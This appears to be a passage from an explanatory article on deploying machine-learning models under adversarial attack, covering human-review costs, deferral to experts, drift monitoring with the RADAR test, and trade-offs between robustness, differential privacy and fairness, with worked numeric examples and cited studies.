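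Suppose an error costs €50, a review costs €2, and reviewers are wrong 2% of the time. A review then costs €3 (€2 for the reviewer's time and €1 in expected mistakes), so it is worthwhile when the model has more than a 6% chance of being wrong. This rule handles difficult ordinary cases well, but an attacker can make a standard model almost certain of a wrong answer, so the rule would let many attacked inputs through without review.

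Running a standard model and a robust model side by side avoids this problem. The system acts when they agree and sends the case to a person when they disagree. In Bunzel's figures, the best standard model is right on 99.5% of ordinary images and the most robust one on 93.6%, so they disagree on at most 6.9%. Under attack, the robust model is right on 75.28% of images, and for those images the system either acts correctly or sends the case to a person. At €2 per review, this adds at most €0.21 per ordinary image to the cost of using the standard model alone, including the cost of reviewers' mistakes. Using only the robust model would add €2.95.

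This estimate assumes that people are reliable and that decisions can wait. A reviewer can usually recognise the object in a slightly altered photograph, but a false income on an application may fool both the reviewer and the model. The rule that decides who handles each case is also open to attack. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attackers who alter inputs to send them to a less accurate expert, or to an accomplice who earns money for each case.

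*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) warns that people may trust imperfect experts too much, that errors may fall unevenly on different groups, and that responsibility can become unclear. Errors can be uneven even if the software applies the same rule to everyone. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) discusses systems that give a person a list of likely answers. People decide more accurately with shorter lists, but the lists tend to be longer for groups on which the model is less accurate, so those groups benefit less.

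### Monitoring whether the decision is still good

A company that worries more about changing conditions than about attackers can use the best decision for ordinary times and replace it when conditions change, which saves the price of robustness until then. If the bank offers full loans and takes 1,000 applicants to notice a downturn, the delay costs €28,000, as much as the secured loan would have cost over 1,750 applicants in ordinary times.

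It is hard to decide which changes matter. Suppose the shop that orders 110 units sees demand change from between 80 and 120 to between 50 and 130, with every value equally likely. Average demand falls and the expected cost doubles from €15 to €30, but 110 is still the best order. If demand moves to between 100 and 140 instead, the expected cost of ordering 110 is €35, compared with €15 for the best order, 130. An alarm that responds to any change in demand would go off in both cases, but the shop needs to change its order only in the second.

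Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, published a test called RADAR in August 2026 that measures this difference directly. For a deployed decision $z_0$, it estimates

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z_0;X)\big] - \min_{z}\ \mathbb{E}\big[f(z;X)\big],$$

where $f$ is the cost and the averages are over current conditions $X$. The test has three steps:

1. Use the old data to infer how the decision-maker weighed competing goals, such as cost and speed, by finding the weights under which the deployed decision was the best choice.
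2. Find the best decision for half of the new data, using those weights.
3. Compare the two decisions on the other half, and raise an alarm if the deployed one is worse by more than a chosen tolerance and the excess is too large to be chance.

They tested it on a simulated shop that divides its shelf space between three kinds of product, and simulated each kind of change 50 times. The harmful change in this table makes the shop's allocation worse than the best one, but barely affects what the shop actually spends. The figures show how often each test raised an alarm:

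| Change in conditions | RADAR | Test for a change in the average | Test for any change in the data | Test for a change in the decision's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large but harmless | 6% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Medium, harmful | 38% | 4% | 28% | 10% |
| Large, harmful | 68% | 14% | 66% | 4% |

RADAR rarely raised false alarms, but it missed about a third of the large harmful changes. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu warn that the absence of an alarm does not prove that the decision is still good.

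The researchers also applied RADAR to Atlanta's police zones, which the city set in December 2011 and replaced in March 2019. RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016, while a standard test for changing data raised one at every check. The new zones reduced the imbalance in workload by 43%, so a better plan existed by 2019. This is a single case, which the researchers examined afterwards with a tolerance they chose themselves. RADAR also depends on the right formula for the cost. If several sets of weights explain the original decision equally well but give different answers about whether it is still good enough, collecting more new data will not settle the question.

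### When the system must also be private or fair

If the law requires a system to protect private data, the right baseline for measuring the accuracy lost to robustness is the best private model. In an invented example, suppose a private model is 88% accurate, and adding robust training lowers that by 10 points to 78% but gives 50% accuracy under attack. If all errors are equally harmful and the private model fails on every altered input, robust training breaks even when attackers alter 16.7% of inputs. The 5.9-point loss of a robust model without privacy protection is a poor guide to the loss in this case.

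The usual standard is differential privacy. It requires that, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person's record and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$P\big(M(D)\in S\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(D')\in S\big) + \delta,$$

where $M$ is the training procedure. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, one person's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Engineers usually achieve this by limiting how far each example can push the model during training and adding random noise to each update.

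Both steps can harm robustness and fairness. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) prove for a simple network that the noise adds an error that grows as a group's share of the data shrinks, or as its distinguishing features become fainter relative to the noise. The network also learns meaningless patterns from the noise, which attackers can exploit. Limiting each example's influence also causes unfairness, as Cresswell explains, because examples from rare groups tend to have the largest errors. If the limit is 1, an example that would have pushed the model by 4 loses three quarters of its influence, while one that would have pushed it by 1 loses nothing.

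Robust training can also weaken privacy, because it can make the model depend more on individual examples. Cresswell cites an experiment in which all six defences tested against altered inputs made it easier to tell whether a given person's data had been used in training. Conversely, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) found that three defences that stop attackers from reconstructing training images made models less robust to altered inputs, and the models that leaked least were the least robust. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) extends the finding to newer defences, using stronger attacks.

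Privacy fits better with robustness to corrupted training data. A method whose output hardly changes when someone corrupts a few records reveals little about any one record, and *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses a general technique for converting robust methods into private ones. *The Cost of Trust in Machine Learning* (Allouah, 2025) finds that robust training can reduce the work of removing someone's data from a model later. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies models that many computers, some of them malicious, train together. Adding more privacy narrowed the gap between the model's performance on training data and on new data when privacy protection was strong, but widened it when protection was weaker.

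Defences can also interact in ways that are hard to predict from testing each one alone. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 700 combinations of defences on a small CIFAR-10 classifier. Over 95% of the combinations that included a defence applied before or during training showed an interaction. Some interactions were helpful, such as the one between removing suspicious training images and then training adversarially, but adversarial training and differential privacy conflicted. Defences applied after training were easier to combine.

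The order of defenses also matters. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied pairs of safety, privacy and fairness methods to six language models, one after the other. In 57 of 144 cases, the later method achieved its own goal but weakened the earlier one. When adversarial safety training followed a fairness method, it undid 19% to 72% of the fairness gain in all 12 cases. In the reverse order, the fairness method weakened the safety training in only six of 12 cases, and by at most 42%. Meng and colleagues ran each combination once, so another run could change the percentages. Still, a builder who needs both has reason to try safety training first.

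Robust training can also widen differences between groups by itself. In an invented example, it lowers accuracy on clean inputs by an average of 5.9 points, with a loss of 4.4 points for a majority that makes up 80% of cases and 11.9 points for the remaining 20%. If the model is right on 75.28% of attacked inputs in both groups and all errors are equally serious, the protection breaks even at an attack rate of 5.5% for the majority and 13.6% for the minority. At an attack rate of 10%, it reduces errors on average but increases them for the minority.
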